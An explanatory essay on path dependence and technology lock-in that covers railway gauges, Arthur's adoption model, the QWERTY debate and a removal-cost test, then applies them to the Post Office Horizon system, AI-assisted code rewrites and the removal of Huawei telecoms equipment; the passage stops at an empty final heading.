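# Path dependence and the difficulty of removing entrenched AI systems

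## What path dependence and lock-in mean

Some technologies are hard to remove once people have built other things around them. Spain's railways, for example, were built with a different gauge (the distance between the rails) from France's, so ordinary trains cannot run straight through from one network to the other. This mismatch has cost more as Spain's economy has become part of the European Union's. Converting the tracks would solve the problem, but the economic historian Douglas Puffert, in a survey of such cases, reports an estimated cost of $5 billion, which was enough to rule it out.

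Economists call this path dependence because the outcome depends on the order of earlier events and choices, not only on present conditions. One common result is lock-in, a state in which users keep a technology, whatever its merits, because leaving would cost each of them more than staying. The switching cost is the cost of changing from one system to another, including time, retraining, new approvals and interrupted service as well as money. Lock-in of this kind can end when the costs of leaving or staying change, so it is a weaker idea than long-term lock-in, in which some feature of the world stays fixed for centuries. It is also more general than carbon lock-in, in which energy systems remain dependent on fossil-fuel equipment.

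"Removing" a technology can mean replacing it or withdrawing it. Replacement is swapping a system for another of the same kind, as when a bank moves from one supplier's AI model to another's. Withdrawal is ending the use of that kind of system, so that people do the work some other way or nobody does it, as when a hospital stops using AI to read scans and its doctors read them unaided. Withdrawal is much easier with a fallback, meaning a working way to carry on without the system, such as paper forms, trained staff or an older model. Nearly all the famous cases in the economics of lock-in concern replacement, such as switching from one railway gauge or keyboard layout to another. Economists have written much less about withdrawal.

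### How a gauge outlasted its trains

Over half of the world's railway routes use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, which comes from horse-drawn coal carts. The engineer George Stephenson had worked on a mining tramway near Newcastle with that gauge, and he used it again for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. Many early builders in Europe and North America copied that railway. Stephenson's rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches, and according to Puffert, most engineers since then have favoured a broader gauge than Stephenson's.

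None of the original track or rolling stock is still in use, so long-lived equipment cannot be the whole explanation. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economist Paul David named three conditions that together can keep a choice in place. He took them from the history of the typewriter, but they are easier to see on a railway.

One is technical interrelatedness, which means that the parts have to fit each other. A railway replaces worn-out wheels with ones that fit its existing track, and worn-out track with track that fits its existing wheels. The whole system almost never needs replacing at once, so the track gauge stays the same even after every original part has been replaced.

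A technology has increasing returns when it becomes more worth adopting as more people adopt it. A railway, for example, benefits when its neighbours use the same track gauge, because wagons can run from one line to the next without anyone unloading them at the junction. New lines therefore nearly always took the gauge of the line they joined, even where their engineers wanted a different one.

David called the remaining condition the quasi-irreversibility of investment. Money spent on re-laying track, or years spent learning a skill, cannot be recovered by switching later, and this creates switching costs. Interrelated parts make gradual change impractical, and increasing returns make a change worthwhile only if many owners switch together, which requires negotiation and adds to the cost.

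The investment need not be physical. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, pointed out that the information channels and codes an organisation needs to function resemble durable capital. On that view, an office that builds its file formats, forms and job descriptions around its software has made a sunk investment, as a railway does when it lays track.

None of this makes change impossible, and many railways have changed gauge. North America had six gauges in wide use by the 1870s, but once demand for long-distance traffic grew, companies merged or cooperated and settled on a single standard fairly quickly. Britain's Great Western Railway gave up its own gauge in 1892. Australia and India were still working on the problem a century later. Puffert argues that diversity lasted where the nonstandard networks had already grown large and expensive to convert before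 anyone saw what conversion would be worth.

### Arthur's model, with numbers

The economist W. Brian Arthur worked out how increasing returns can turn a small accident into a lasting result. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) opens with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may choose either side of the road. At first, drivers use both sides. Then one side gets ahead by chance, everyone finds it safer to join, and soon all the cars are on that side, which need not be the better one. After that, a small payment to individual drivers for switching would achieve nothing.

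*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), the published version, makes the argument precise. Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time in random order. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Before anyone has adopted either, each person would get a payoff of 10 from their preferred technology and 8 from the other. Each technology's payoff then rises by 1 for every 10 people who have already adopted it. Each newcomer chooses whichever has the higher payoff at that moment and keeps it.

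Take a newcomer who prefers B. If *n*A people have adopted A and *n*B have adopted B, she will go against her own taste when

8 + *n*A/10 > 10 + *n*B/10, that is, when *n*A − *n*B > 20.

When A's lead is exactly 20, the two options are worth the same to her, and we assume she follows her own preference. Leads are whole numbers, so the market tips to A when A is 21 ahead. From then on everybody chooses A, and its lead can only grow. The market tips to B in the same way when B is 21 ahead, a lead of −21.

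Between those two barriers each arrival moves the lead up or down by one with equal odds, like a gambler betting a coin at a time. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix that restates the model in terms of probability theory, points out that this is the old problem of the gambler's ruin. The solution is short. Write *n*S for the barrier at which A wins (+21) and *n*R for the one at which B wins (−21). A's chance of winning from a lead of *x* must be the average of its chances from *x* − 1 and *x* + 1, because those are the two places the next arrival can lead. Only a straight line has that property, and it has to run from 0 at *n*R to 1 at *n*S. So the chance that A wins is

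(*x* − *n*R) / (*n*S − *n*R) = (*x* + 21) / 42.

A similar argument gives the average number of further adoptions before the market tips, (21 − *x*)(21 + *x*).

| A's lead | Chance that A wins | Average adoptions until lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 441 |
| 5 | 62% | 416 |
| 10 | 74% | 341 |
| 15 | 86% | 216 |
| 20 | 98% | 41 |

A can gain a lead of 10 without being better, simply because a run of early customers happened to like it, and that lead gives it a 31 in 42 chance of taking the whole market. An observer who knew every payoff and every preference could predict that one technology would take the whole market, but not which one. Stronger feedback causes lock-in much sooner. If payoffs rose by 1 for every 5 adopters instead of every 10, a lead of 11 would be enough for lock-in, which would take an average of 121 adoptions from an even start instead of 441.

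The same arithmetic shows why timing matters to a government that wants B. If it offers each adopter of B a subsidy of 1, people who prefer B will keep choosing it until A is more than 30 ahead. If it waits until A's lead is 100, it needs a subsidy of 8 just to keep those who prefer B, and more than 12 to win over those who prefer A. Arthur concluded that a government with a clear favourite does best to tilt the process at the start. He warned that small subsidies will not bring back a technology that has already lost, while large ones may drive out the winner.

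Two of Arthur's assumptions limit what his model can show about removal. First, adopters never give up what they have chosen, so lock-in here concerns newcomers' choices, and the model includes no switching cost for existing adopters. Second, and more important, Arthur assumed that an adopter whose old machine fails needs a working one and so must choose A or B. The model therefore describes competition between substitutes and does not prove that a society cannot give up a *kind* of technology.

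Lock-in is not certain, even among substitutes. Both technologies can survive if learning ends and the payoffs level off. Arthur's example was cotton spinning, where two types of machine shared the market up to the 1920s because manufacturers had access to different grades of raw cotton.

### The quarrel over QWERTY

The argument so far does not depend on the winning technology being bad. The claim that markets do get stuck with bad technologies relies heavily on the example of the QWERTY keyboard.

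Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Its metal typebars tended to jam when struck in quick succession, so he rearranged the letters by trial and error to reduce jamming. Remington, the arms maker, took over manufacture in 1873 and completed the layout now called QWERTY. At the start of the 1880s there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival designs without typebars were appearing. Some of these had a more sensible keyboard, with a home row of ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. QWERTY had nevertheless become the standard by the middle of the 1890s.

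David explained this by touch typing, which arrived late in the 1880s and which teachers first taught on Remington's layout. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, so new typists learned the same layout. Manufacturers could change the keys on their machines cheaply, but typists could not easily retrain, so manufacturers adapted to the typists. QWERTY therefore persisted far more because of typists' skills than because of the hardware.

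David added that the industry had settled too early on "the *wrong* system". As evidence, he cited the rival layout that August Dvorak patented in 1932 and US Navy experiments from the 1940s. He reported that the experiments had shown that retraining a group of typists paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined those tests in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and reported virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. A 1956 study by the US General Services Administration also failed to replicate the Navy result, finding QWERTY at least as efficient, according to *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, on the general-interest website Interesting Thing of the Day. Puffert, who agrees with David on most points, thinks QWERTY still has some disadvantage. Liebowitz and Margolis cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage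 at 2 to 6 per cent at most, and the ergonomist Donald Norman estimated about 10 per cent. Puffert grants that the cost of switching would outweigh a benefit of that size. He also notes that the critics never addressed David's account of who taught the early typists, so the claim that QWERTY won because of historical events has held up better than the claim that it is inferior.

Liebowitz and Margolis's larger objection was theoretical. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they sorted path dependence into three degrees. In the first degree, an early choice constrains later ones but leaves nobody worse off. Their example is a person who once parted his hair on the left and has done so ever since. In the second degree, the choice turns out badly for reasons nobody could have known at the time. In the third degree, people could have known of a better option and reached it at a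 cost below its value, but did not take it. They argued that only the third degree is a market error, and that it should be rare because somebody can make money by fixing any inefficiency worth fixing.

They tested the point on one of Arthur's own examples, in which everybody has the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 to each of the first ten adopters, and its value rises by 1 with each following group of ten. Technology B starts at 4 but rises by 3 each time. The first person takes A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody ever tries B. After a hundred people have adopted A, their total value is 1,450, compared with the 1,750 they would have got from B.

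Suppose that someone owns B. To win the first twenty customers, the owner must offer discounts totaling a little over 90 to compensate them for passing up A's payoff of 10. After that, B is the better deal even without a discount, and the owner can charge the last seventy customers up to 840 in total before any of them would prefer A. An owner who knew this would offer the discounts. On this argument, the bad outcome occurs only if people know enough to make B a real option but nobody is in a position to profit from it.

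David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, answered that the third degree is close to a contradiction. If everyone would gain from moving even after paying all the costs of the move, rational people would already have moved, and the situation would not last long. He and Arthur had instead used lock-in to mean a stable state that people leave only when something outside it changes, such as a new invention or law. He added that the cost of repair may be a result of the early choice. For example, firms spent heavily at the end of the 1990s to stop old software failing when the year 2000 arrived. The spending was sensible by then, but other date formats that were never adopted might have been trivial to modify.

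Puffert's reply is simpler and probably stronger. The owner in the example can see all the payoffs, but pioneers generally cannot. Remington's engineers did not foresee touch-typing manuals, and many early railway builders thought they were serving local traffic. Liebowitz and Margolis can classify such cases as second-degree path dependence, where nobody is to blame, but the losses still exist.

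Liebowitz and Margolis disagree with David partly because they are asking about different points in time. Someone deciding today whether to remove a system should ask, as Liebowitz and Margolis do, whether the future gains from removing it exceed the future costs. David asks whether an earlier choice could have kept those costs down, which is a question for someone deciding whether to adopt a system.

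A replacement AI system usually has an owner, a rival supplier that can profit from luring customers away and can offer them discounts and free retraining to switch. Nobody owns paper forms or unaided staff in that sense, so nobody can expect to earn back the cost of promoting them. The market remedy for lock-in should therefore work much better for replacing an AI system than for withdrawing one, though neither side of the debate draws this conclusion.

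It can fail for replacement too. British railways kept hauling small coal wagons until the middle of the twentieth century, long after larger ones had become practical. The historian Peter Scott, whose work Puffert summarises, calculated that larger wagons under the railways' own control, with the track and depots to match, would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent and given society a return of about 24 per cent. Another historian, Van Vleck, had argued that the small wagons suited customers who wanted small deliveries, but Scott found few who benefited. The obstacle was that collieries owned many of the wagons. The law obliged the railways either to carry these wagons at set rates or to pay heavy compensation, and savings would appear only after most of the old stock had gone, so the investment did not pay for a railway acting alone. After the Second World War the government nationalised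 both the railways and the mines, and the small wagons soon disappeared.

That technology was inferior and its users were stuck with it, whereas QWERTY is only slightly inferior and the case for switching is weak. Yet both are old designs that remained in wide use when a better one was available. Persistence alone therefore does not show that a technology is bad or that its users are trapped. They may keep it because it works, or because the improvement is not worth the disruption. Telling these cases apart requires figures for what the change would cost, what it would bring and who would benefit.

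### Governments, and finding out too late

Many of the systems that people most want removed belong to public bodies, and markets correct those only weakly. In *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics*, the political scientist Paul Pierson (2000) argued that some courses of action in politics become almost impossible to reverse once begun. The sources of increasing returns that Arthur listed for technologies also apply to institutions. A new agency is expensive to set up, its staff get better with practice, other bodies adapt their procedures to it, and people back whatever they expect to last.

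Pierson then argued that Liebowitz and Margolis's objection is weaker in politics than in business. Nobody can patent a good institution and sell it at a profit, and the patents and capital markets in their argument are institutions that someone had to build. He gave three reasons why politics corrects itself less than business does. First, competition and learning are weak, so a tax office with a bad computer system does not lose its taxpayers to a better tax office. Second, politicians have short time horizons, and a minister who pays for removing a system this year may be leaving the benefit to a successor. Third, most political systems deliberately make existing arrangements hard to change, through means such as vetoes and special majorities.

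However, governments can compel everyone to switch at once, which no firm can do. The coal wagons were removed this way. When change requires many owners to act together, a state may be better placed than a market to bring it about if it decides to act, though Pierson's argument is mostly about why states so often do not.

Lack of knowledge is a separate difficulty. In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) described what later writers call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are plain, the technology is part of so much else that control has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, attributes the early ignorance to the fact that a young technology is still changing shape and many of its effects appear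 only when people use it widely and build social and economic arrangements around it.

Collingridge thought that prediction would keep failing even with more research before launch, so people should instead protect their ability to change course by preferring decisions they can reverse and systems they can correct. His case studies examined what makes a mature technology rigid, including long lead times, large scale, competition between users and the entrenched positions of those involved. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more readily than they engage with the rest of his work. This is unfortunate because his advice is more useful than the dilemma. David reached much the same advice by different reasoning. He argued that where early choices reinforce themselves, public policy should keep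 options open for longer than impatient buyers would like, though he acknowledged that this makes people wait for something they could already be using.

The dilemma describes a tendency, and both halves have exceptions. Some harms are obvious early, and an entrenched system can sometimes be easy to remove, especially where the old way of working is still in use alongside the new one.

### A removal test

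A rough calculation brings these pieces together. Let *H* be the harm that removal would avoid each year, *S* the value of the service lost each year, *C* the one-off switching cost, and *T* the number of years the system would otherwise have stayed. Removal is worth it when

*T* × (*H* − *S*) > *C*.

A hypothetical office uses software that causes 3 million euros' worth of harm a year and will run for eight more years unless the office removes it. The amounts below are invented and are in millions of euros.

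| Way of removing it | Harm avoided per year | Service lost per year | Net gain over 8 years | Switching cost | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement with an equally useful system | 3 | 0 | 24 | 10 | Yes |
| Withdrawal, with a fallback built from scratch | 3 | 2 | 8 | 10 | No |
| Withdrawal, with a fallback kept ready | 3 | 2 | 8 | 6 | Yes |
| Withdrawal, with no fallback | 3 | 5 | −16 | 10 | No |

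A more careful calculation would give later years less weight than earlier ones. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, eight years of steady gain are worth about six and a half, which changes none of the four answers. The harm and the software are the same in every row, so the easy replacement in the top row is not evidence that the office could manage without such software at all.

The sum counts gains and losses to everybody, but whoever makes the decision seldom weighs them all. If five-sixths of the harm falls on members of the public, the office itself saves only half a million a year by replacing the software, or 4 million over eight years, and it will not spend 10 million to do so. The coal railways were in that position. A minister who expects to be in the post for two years sees a gain of only 6 million against the same 10 million, even if she counts all the harm. In both cases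 removal is worth the cost to society but not to whoever decides, and the result can fairly be called lock-in. An office that keeps its software because no version of the sum shows a net gain from replacing it is in a different position, and may be right.

Some harms do not belong in such a sum. If a system leads to innocent people being punished, a court may order an end to its use regardless of the switching cost. But the order does not replace the service the system provided. In the bottom row of the table, removal leaves the office 2 million a year worse off even if the switching cost falls to zero, so the office would need a fallback.

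## The Post Office's Horizon system, known to be faulty and still running

The government-owned British Post Office has wanted to replace Horizon, its branch accounting software, since 2012. Horizon's errors led courts to convict around 1,000 innocent people. It still processes customer transactions at about 11,500 branches, and the Post Office hopes to stop using it by 2030.

### False shortfalls

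Horizon replaced paper accounts at about 14,000 branches in 1999, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office Horizon scandal explained*. ICL, a subsidiary of the Japanese technology company Fujitsu, supplied the system. Sub-postmasters, who run their branches as small businesses, did their accounts on Horizon, and the Post Office held them responsible for any money that seemed to be missing.

An accounting system like Horizon keeps a running total of the cash a branch should hold, which the sub-postmaster compares with the cash in the till. If a customer pays in £500 and a bug records the deposit twice, the system expects £500 more than the till holds, and the branch appears to have lost the money. Sub-postmasters often paid such shortfalls themselves, and many faced prosecution.

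Around 1,000 people were wrongfully convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to LBC's *Post Office names Fujitsu's replacements to run scandal-hit Horizon system*. A further 10,000 can claim compensation because the Post Office made them cover losses that never happened. The London Economic's *Post Office pay £47m to extend Horizon IT contract for another year* reports that the High Court ruled in 2019 that Horizon contained "bugs, errors and defects" and that there was a material risk it had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. By the end of September 2026 more than 14,000 claimants had received over £1.7 billion, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

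Branches now use a later version of the software, and it is harder to say how faulty this version is. In a 2024 survey for the public inquiry into the scandal, 70 per cent of respondents had experienced unexplained discrepancies since 2020. Miscounts can cause discrepancies as well as bugs can, so the survey does not measure the software's error rate, but 70 per cent is a poor result for an accounting system.

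The Post Office has clearly changed how it uses Horizon's figures. It says it has brought no Horizon prosecutions since 2015. When it extended Fujitsu's contract to March 2026, it also dropped the company's duties to support prosecutions and litigation, according to its notice *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (March 2025). The worst harm came from treating the software's output as proof of theft. The Post Office could stop doing that without removing the software, and stopping made removal less urgent.

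### From IBM to Accenture

The government knew before the Post Office signed the contract that leaving Horizon could be expensive. In May 1999 a Treasury document sent to the prime minister, Tony Blair, warned that ICL would not grant permanent licences for all the intellectual property in Horizon. If the Post Office wanted another supplier, the owner of those rights "would be in a strong position to drive a costly settlement". The BBC obtained the document, and *Post Office paid Fujitsu over £600m despite plans to replace faulty Horizon*, in the trade magazine Asian Trader, summarises the BBC's investigation.

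The Post Office began looking for new suppliers in 2012. A £40 million replacement project with IBM failed in 2016, and the Post Office paid IBM about £10 million when it pulled out, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs could be unintentionally going easy on tech 'parasite'*. In June 2016, the Post Office's chairman, Tim Parker, said changing the system would carry "considerable risk".

The Post Office next planned to move Horizon from Fujitsu's two data centres in Belfast to Amazon's cloud. It hired the consulting company Accenture to help in 2022 but gave up that November, at a cost of £31 million, according to the BBC's *Post Office paid Fujitsu £95m to extend Horizon*. The ageing data centres then had to last longer than planned. The Post Office agreed to pay Fujitsu about £36 million more, partly for what it called "fortification" works there, according to the technology news site The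 Stack.

Meanwhile the Post Office was building a successor, New Branch IT (NBIT), which was supposed to be finished by March 2024 at a cost of about £200 million. Early that year it was handling basic mail transactions in two pilot branches. Government reviewers rated the project "currently unachievable" after its budget had grown from £180 million to £1.1 billion and its delay had reached up to five years, according to Computer Weekly's *Can the Post Office project to replace Horizon be rescued*. Later estimates reached £2 billion, and staff heard that the government had refused to fund running costs of £1 million a week, according to Asian Trader's *Post Office renews Fujitsu deal; Scandal's oldest victim slams 'paltry' compensation*. The Post Office dropped NBIT soon after its new chair, Nigel Railton, launched a turnaround plan in November 2024, according to BBC's *Post Office Horizon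 IT contract extended for another year*.

NBIT's failure also left the Post Office too little time to find another system. By the Post Office's own account, serious delays became apparent in October 2023, when Fujitsu's contract had 17 months left. It judged that too short to choose and introduce a different system, so it extended the contract to March 2026. It started a new competition in the summer of 2025, but that could not finish in time either, so it extended the contract again, to March 2027. In the notice for the second extension, the Post Office warned that it might need another 6 to 12 months.

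Extensions and stopgap contracts since 2012 have cost more than £600 million. The Post Office originally valued the whole contract at £846.7 million, and it now stands at £2.479 billion before value added tax (a 20 per cent sales tax).

The Post Office plans to replace Fujitsu before it replaces Horizon. Computer Weekly's *Fujitsu finally thrown out of Post Office in £500m Horizon replacement deals* reported in May 2026 that Accenture will first take over running the existing software, and the American company One View Commerce will supply new software for the counters. The widely quoted values of these awards, £322.8 million and £169.2 million, include VAT, whereas the usual figures for Fujitsu's extensions do not. To make them comparable, the table uses the values in the Post Office's call for bids, *Horizon Replacement Services* (2025), and adds 20 per cent VAT to Fujitsu's.

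| Contract | Initial term | Before VAT | With VAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujitsu, extension | April 2025 to March 2026 | £63m | £75.6m |
| Fujitsu, extension | April 2026 to March 2027 | £41m | £49.2m |
| Accenture, running Horizon and managing the change | 5 years | £269m | £322.8m |
| One View Commerce, new counter software | 10 years | £141m | £169.2m |

Accenture signed in June 2026. The Post Office put off signing the other contract three times (Computer Weekly, *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time*, 2026). At the end of June it withdrew its written assessments of the bids and issued revised ones, but the winner did not change. OneView Commerce (2026) announced on 24 August that it had signed.

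Paul Anastassi, the Post Office's chief technology officer, expected Fujitsu to leave 8 to 12 months after both contracts were signed. Counting from August 2026, that would be between April and August 2027, so the warning about a further extension looks well founded. He also said Horizon would be completely gone by 2030, which means branches will still use it for roughly three years after Fujitsu leaves. The 2030 date is ambitious, given that the call for bids allowed the Post Office up to three years just to start work on the new counter software.

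### What kept it in place

All of these projects aimed to replace Horizon. Branches used paper before 1999, but they now handle 9 million customer sessions a week and serve the customers of more than 30 banks, so the whole network could not realistically return to paper. The Post Office therefore needs a working successor before it can switch Horizon off.

Finding a replacement has been difficult partly because of how Fujitsu built Horizon. The Post Office describes it as five systems in one, covering financial services, banking, government services, mail and retail, and written in outdated programming languages. This is an example of David's technical interrelatedness, in software rather than track and wheels. Horizon was also bespoke, and throughout the Horizon years the Post Office insisted on software designed for its own purposes. As late as November 2025 it maintained that no product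 on the market met all its needs without significant development or customisation. By then it was already inviting bids for an off-the-shelf product with as little customisation as possible. If no product fits and the Post Office keeps customisation to a minimum, it will have to change some of its own procedures to suit the software.

Fujitsu's ownership of the core software made Horizon even harder to replace. Ian Makgill, a procurement specialist, told the BBC that the Post Office had been unable to leave because Fujitsu held these rights, and that building a successor without them would have meant starting from scratch, possibly at a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds. The Post Office obtained a process for accessing some of Fujitsu's intellectual property only in its 2021 contract extension, whereas European rules now require some organisations to plan their exit in advance. But ownership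 cannot be the whole explanation, because the Post Office bought some of the rights for £10 million in 2023 and still could not leave.

Knowledge of how the system works seems at least as important. In 2023 the Post Office justified keeping Fujitsu by citing the danger of an "incomplete transfer of know-how". Accenture's takeover involves moving "key people" as well as software. Buying the rights doesn't provide that knowledge, and a supplier gains more of it every year it stays.

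The Post Office is already acquiring new dependencies of this kind. Escher, which supplied part of the original Horizon, lost the competition for the counter software but has still won a £12 million contract, without competition, for a module that guides staff through complex postal transactions. The Post Office chose Escher because it alone owns the code and has the know-how to develop it, according to Stotles' *Product Journey Engine (PJE) Development and Configuration Services*, a copy of the official notice. Accenture has also won £54 million of other computing work without a tender because it already knew the systems, as The Stack's *Post Office skips tender to spend another £54m with Accenture* reports. These sums are small beside Fujitsu's, and giving work to a supplier that already understands it can be sensible, but the same arguments kept Fujitsu in place.

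The changeover is another obstacle. Horizon has about 50,000 users, most of them in franchised branches that the Post Office does not manage directly. The network cannot close while engineers install a replacement, so the old and new systems will have to run side by side for a time, which means paying for both. In its call for bids, the Post Office listed "complexities arising from the branch network" among the known risks to the timetable.

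A shortage of money also helped keep Horizon running. A government spokesperson attributed its survival to "past under-investment", but the government owns the Post Office and had reportedly declined to pay NBIT's running costs. Procurement law did little to stop the extensions from adding up. The Post Office justified the latest one by calculating that its £41 million cost was 4.8 per cent of the original contract value, far below the legal limit of 50 per cent. It did not have to count the earlier extensions, although the contract had by then grown to nearly three times its original value.

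Official denial is the hardest cause to weigh. Computer Weekly published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in 2009, and the Post Office fought their claims for another decade. During that time it had little financial reason to act, because when a sub-postmaster paid to cover a false shortfall, the money did not appear in the Post Office's accounts as a cost of using Horizon. Denial also made it awkward to argue that Horizon should be replaced because it was unsafe. But denial does more to explain why the harm went on for so long than why the software is still there, since the Post Office was looking for new suppliers from 2012, while it was still defending Horizon, and is still using the system seven years after the High Court's ruling.

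### What cheap code would change

Much of this history dates from when rewriting a large program took a team of programmers years. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, have changed that. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude, supervised by one engineer, translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into another programming language in 11 days. The original was about 535,000 lines long.

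GitHub, which hosts software projects, rebuilt the program that runs its Copilot coding agent in about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). The new program was more than 800,000 lines long. One engineer led most of the work, with a team's support. He estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

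That is about 15 cents a line. If Horizon had ten million lines, a purely illustrative figure, the AI bill at that rate would be $1.5 million, a tiny fraction of the £410 million before VAT that the Post Office has committed to its two main replacement contracts. The bill excludes the engineers' pay, but even a tenfold error would not change the comparison much.

So outdated languages and tangled code are much weaker excuses for keeping Horizon than they were. Agents could translate it into a modern language, split it into parts and document each one, which would also help a new supplier learn the system. Cheap code should also weaken an owner's bargaining position, because the owner cannot charge hundreds of millions of pounds to release a customer who can commission a substitute for a few million. If such tools had existed in 2012, the "costly settlement" that the Treasury feared would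 have been less of a threat.

Translating a program is easier than replacing Horizon, however, because a translator can check the new version against the old one. Where the two behave differently, the new one is usually wrong. Horizon's own behaviour is in dispute, so a faithful copy could reproduce the errors that the Post Office wants to remove. People would have to decide the right result for each kind of transaction, and banks and government departments would have to accept those decisions. Agents can write the tests once the right results are decided.

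The need for rights and expertise also remains. An agent needs lawful access to Horizon's code to translate it, and the Post Office has bought only some of the rights. The Post Office chose to pay Escher £12 million in 2026, when capable agents were already available. One possible reason is that it was buying postal procedures that already work, which are worth more than the code that implements them. Even if code were cheaper, 50,000 users would still need training, and a public body could still refuse to admit a fault.

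The Police National Computer, Britain's main database of criminal records, is still in use although its replacement is already running. It dates from 1974, and the Home Office began work on the replacement in 2016, aiming to finish by 2020. Officers can now look up people, vehicles and property in the new system, but the government is paying Fujitsu £9.5 million to maintain the old one until March 2027, according to Clubic's *Le Royaume-Uni paie 9,5 millions de livres pour maintenir un système*. The organisations that use the old database, and the other systems that connect to it, still have to be moved to the new one. The government expects to retire the old database in late 2027 or early 2028, once police forces confirm that they can do without it.

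## Removing Huawei equipment from telephone networks

The Post Office still has no working successor to Horizon. Telephone companies that use equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE can already buy equivalent equipment from Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung, so the main obstacles to replacing the Chinese equipment are money and time. Governments in the United States and Europe want it removed because they fear espionage and sabotage. Huawei denies that its equipment is a security risk. The Pentagon has since removed an AI supplier on security grounds too, but there are much better figures on the cost of removing telephone equipment.

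### The American repayment scheme

Under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, reimburses carriers for removing, replacing and disposing of equipment that threatens national security. The scheme, known as "rip and replace", mainly serves carriers with two million customers or fewer. Without reimbursement, a small carrier would bear the whole cost of this work while the security benefit went to the whole country, so few had a reason to start.

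A carrier first sends the FCC a cost estimate, using either the FCC's list of typical prices or its own documented figures. The FCC approves an allocation, then checks the carrier's invoices and repays the reasonable ones. The FCC had received 57,743 claims by the end of May 2026, according to its *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026).

Congress voted $1.9 billion for the scheme in 2020, but the approved cost estimates came to $4.98 billion. At first the FCC could promise only about 39.5 per cent of approved costs, according to RBR's *FCC Repays Big Treasury Loan Following Auction Success*. In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion from the Treasury, and in April 2025 the FCC raised the smaller carriers' allocations to their full estimates. It has repaid the loan, after a June 2026 auction of radio frequencies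 drew winning bids of $3.572 billion.

The first payments from the loan went out on 8 May 2025, and the carriers then had a year to finish, but most missed the deadline. By mid-June 2026 they had certified 53 of 126 projects (42 per cent) as complete, up from 13 in the FCC's December 2025 report, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). The rise may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the same outlet's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026) described those 13 as having started the closing paperwork, a later stage that only 22 projects had reached by June.

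A week before the deadline, the FCC gave 26 companies up to six more months and said it expected to grant no further extensions. Half of the 26 blamed late supplies, including steel, antennas, routers and software. Seven were waiting for permits, often for work on federal or tribal land, and three blamed the weather. The rest could not get customers' consent to enter their homes or had payments on hold during an audit. One company found a migratory bird's nest on a pole, and another, in Alaska, had to send materials by barge and then helicopter because no road reached the sites.

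Complaints of this kind became more common as the deadline approached. The share of carriers reporting supply delays rose from about 17 per cent in the FCC's December report to 35 per cent in June, and the share reporting weather problems rose from 4 to 15 per cent. Some of the increase may be tactical, because carriers about to miss the deadline can get an extension only if the delay is not their fault.

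The shortage of money probably did more damage than any of these. A carrier that could count on being reimbursed less than 40 cents on the dollar had good reason not to begin a job it might be unable to finish. Waiting could also make the job more expensive, since some carriers reported that prices had risen after they submitted their estimates. The FCC itself had not run out of cash, as the claims it had approved by the end of May 2026 came to $1.49 billion, less than Congress had appropriated in 2020.

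It is too early to tell whether $4.98 billion was the right figure. Carriers had finished 42 per cent of the projects but claimed 30 per cent of the money. The estimates may have been high, the small projects may have finished first, or many invoices may not have arrived yet.

### Europe's deadline

In 2020 the European Union adopted a voluntary "toolbox" of security measures for 5G networks, which governments applied unevenly, according to TelecomTV's *EC to crack down on 'high-risk suppliers'*. In January 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed revising the EU Cybersecurity Act to make the removal of high-risk suppliers' equipment compulsory. Mobile operators would have at most 36 months to remove these suppliers' components from the key parts of their networks. The period would start when the list of suppliers appeared, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity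 Act* (2026). The proposal also covered fixed and satellite networks.

Several member governments questioned whether the EU had the power to require removal, since national security is a matter for each state, according to Mondaq's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States' Concerns Over EU Competence*. Germany and Spain came out against compulsory removal in May. Reuters reported that the governments' draft of 22 September 2026 had dropped the 36-month deadline. The time allowed would instead depend on the level of risk, the life of the equipment, operators' replacement cycles, and whether suitable alternatives exist and work with the rest of the network.

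In late November the governments also dropped a proposed power to designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks, because they feared Chinese retaliation. They kept the power to ban or remove individual companies' equipment, according to *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security risks* (Kitson, 2026).

As of early December 2026, none of this is law. The governments still have to agree on a text with the European Parliament, which could try to restore the deadline. Strand Consult expects the act to take effect in 2028, according to its *Fact-Check* of an industry study.

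### What removal would cost, and who is counting

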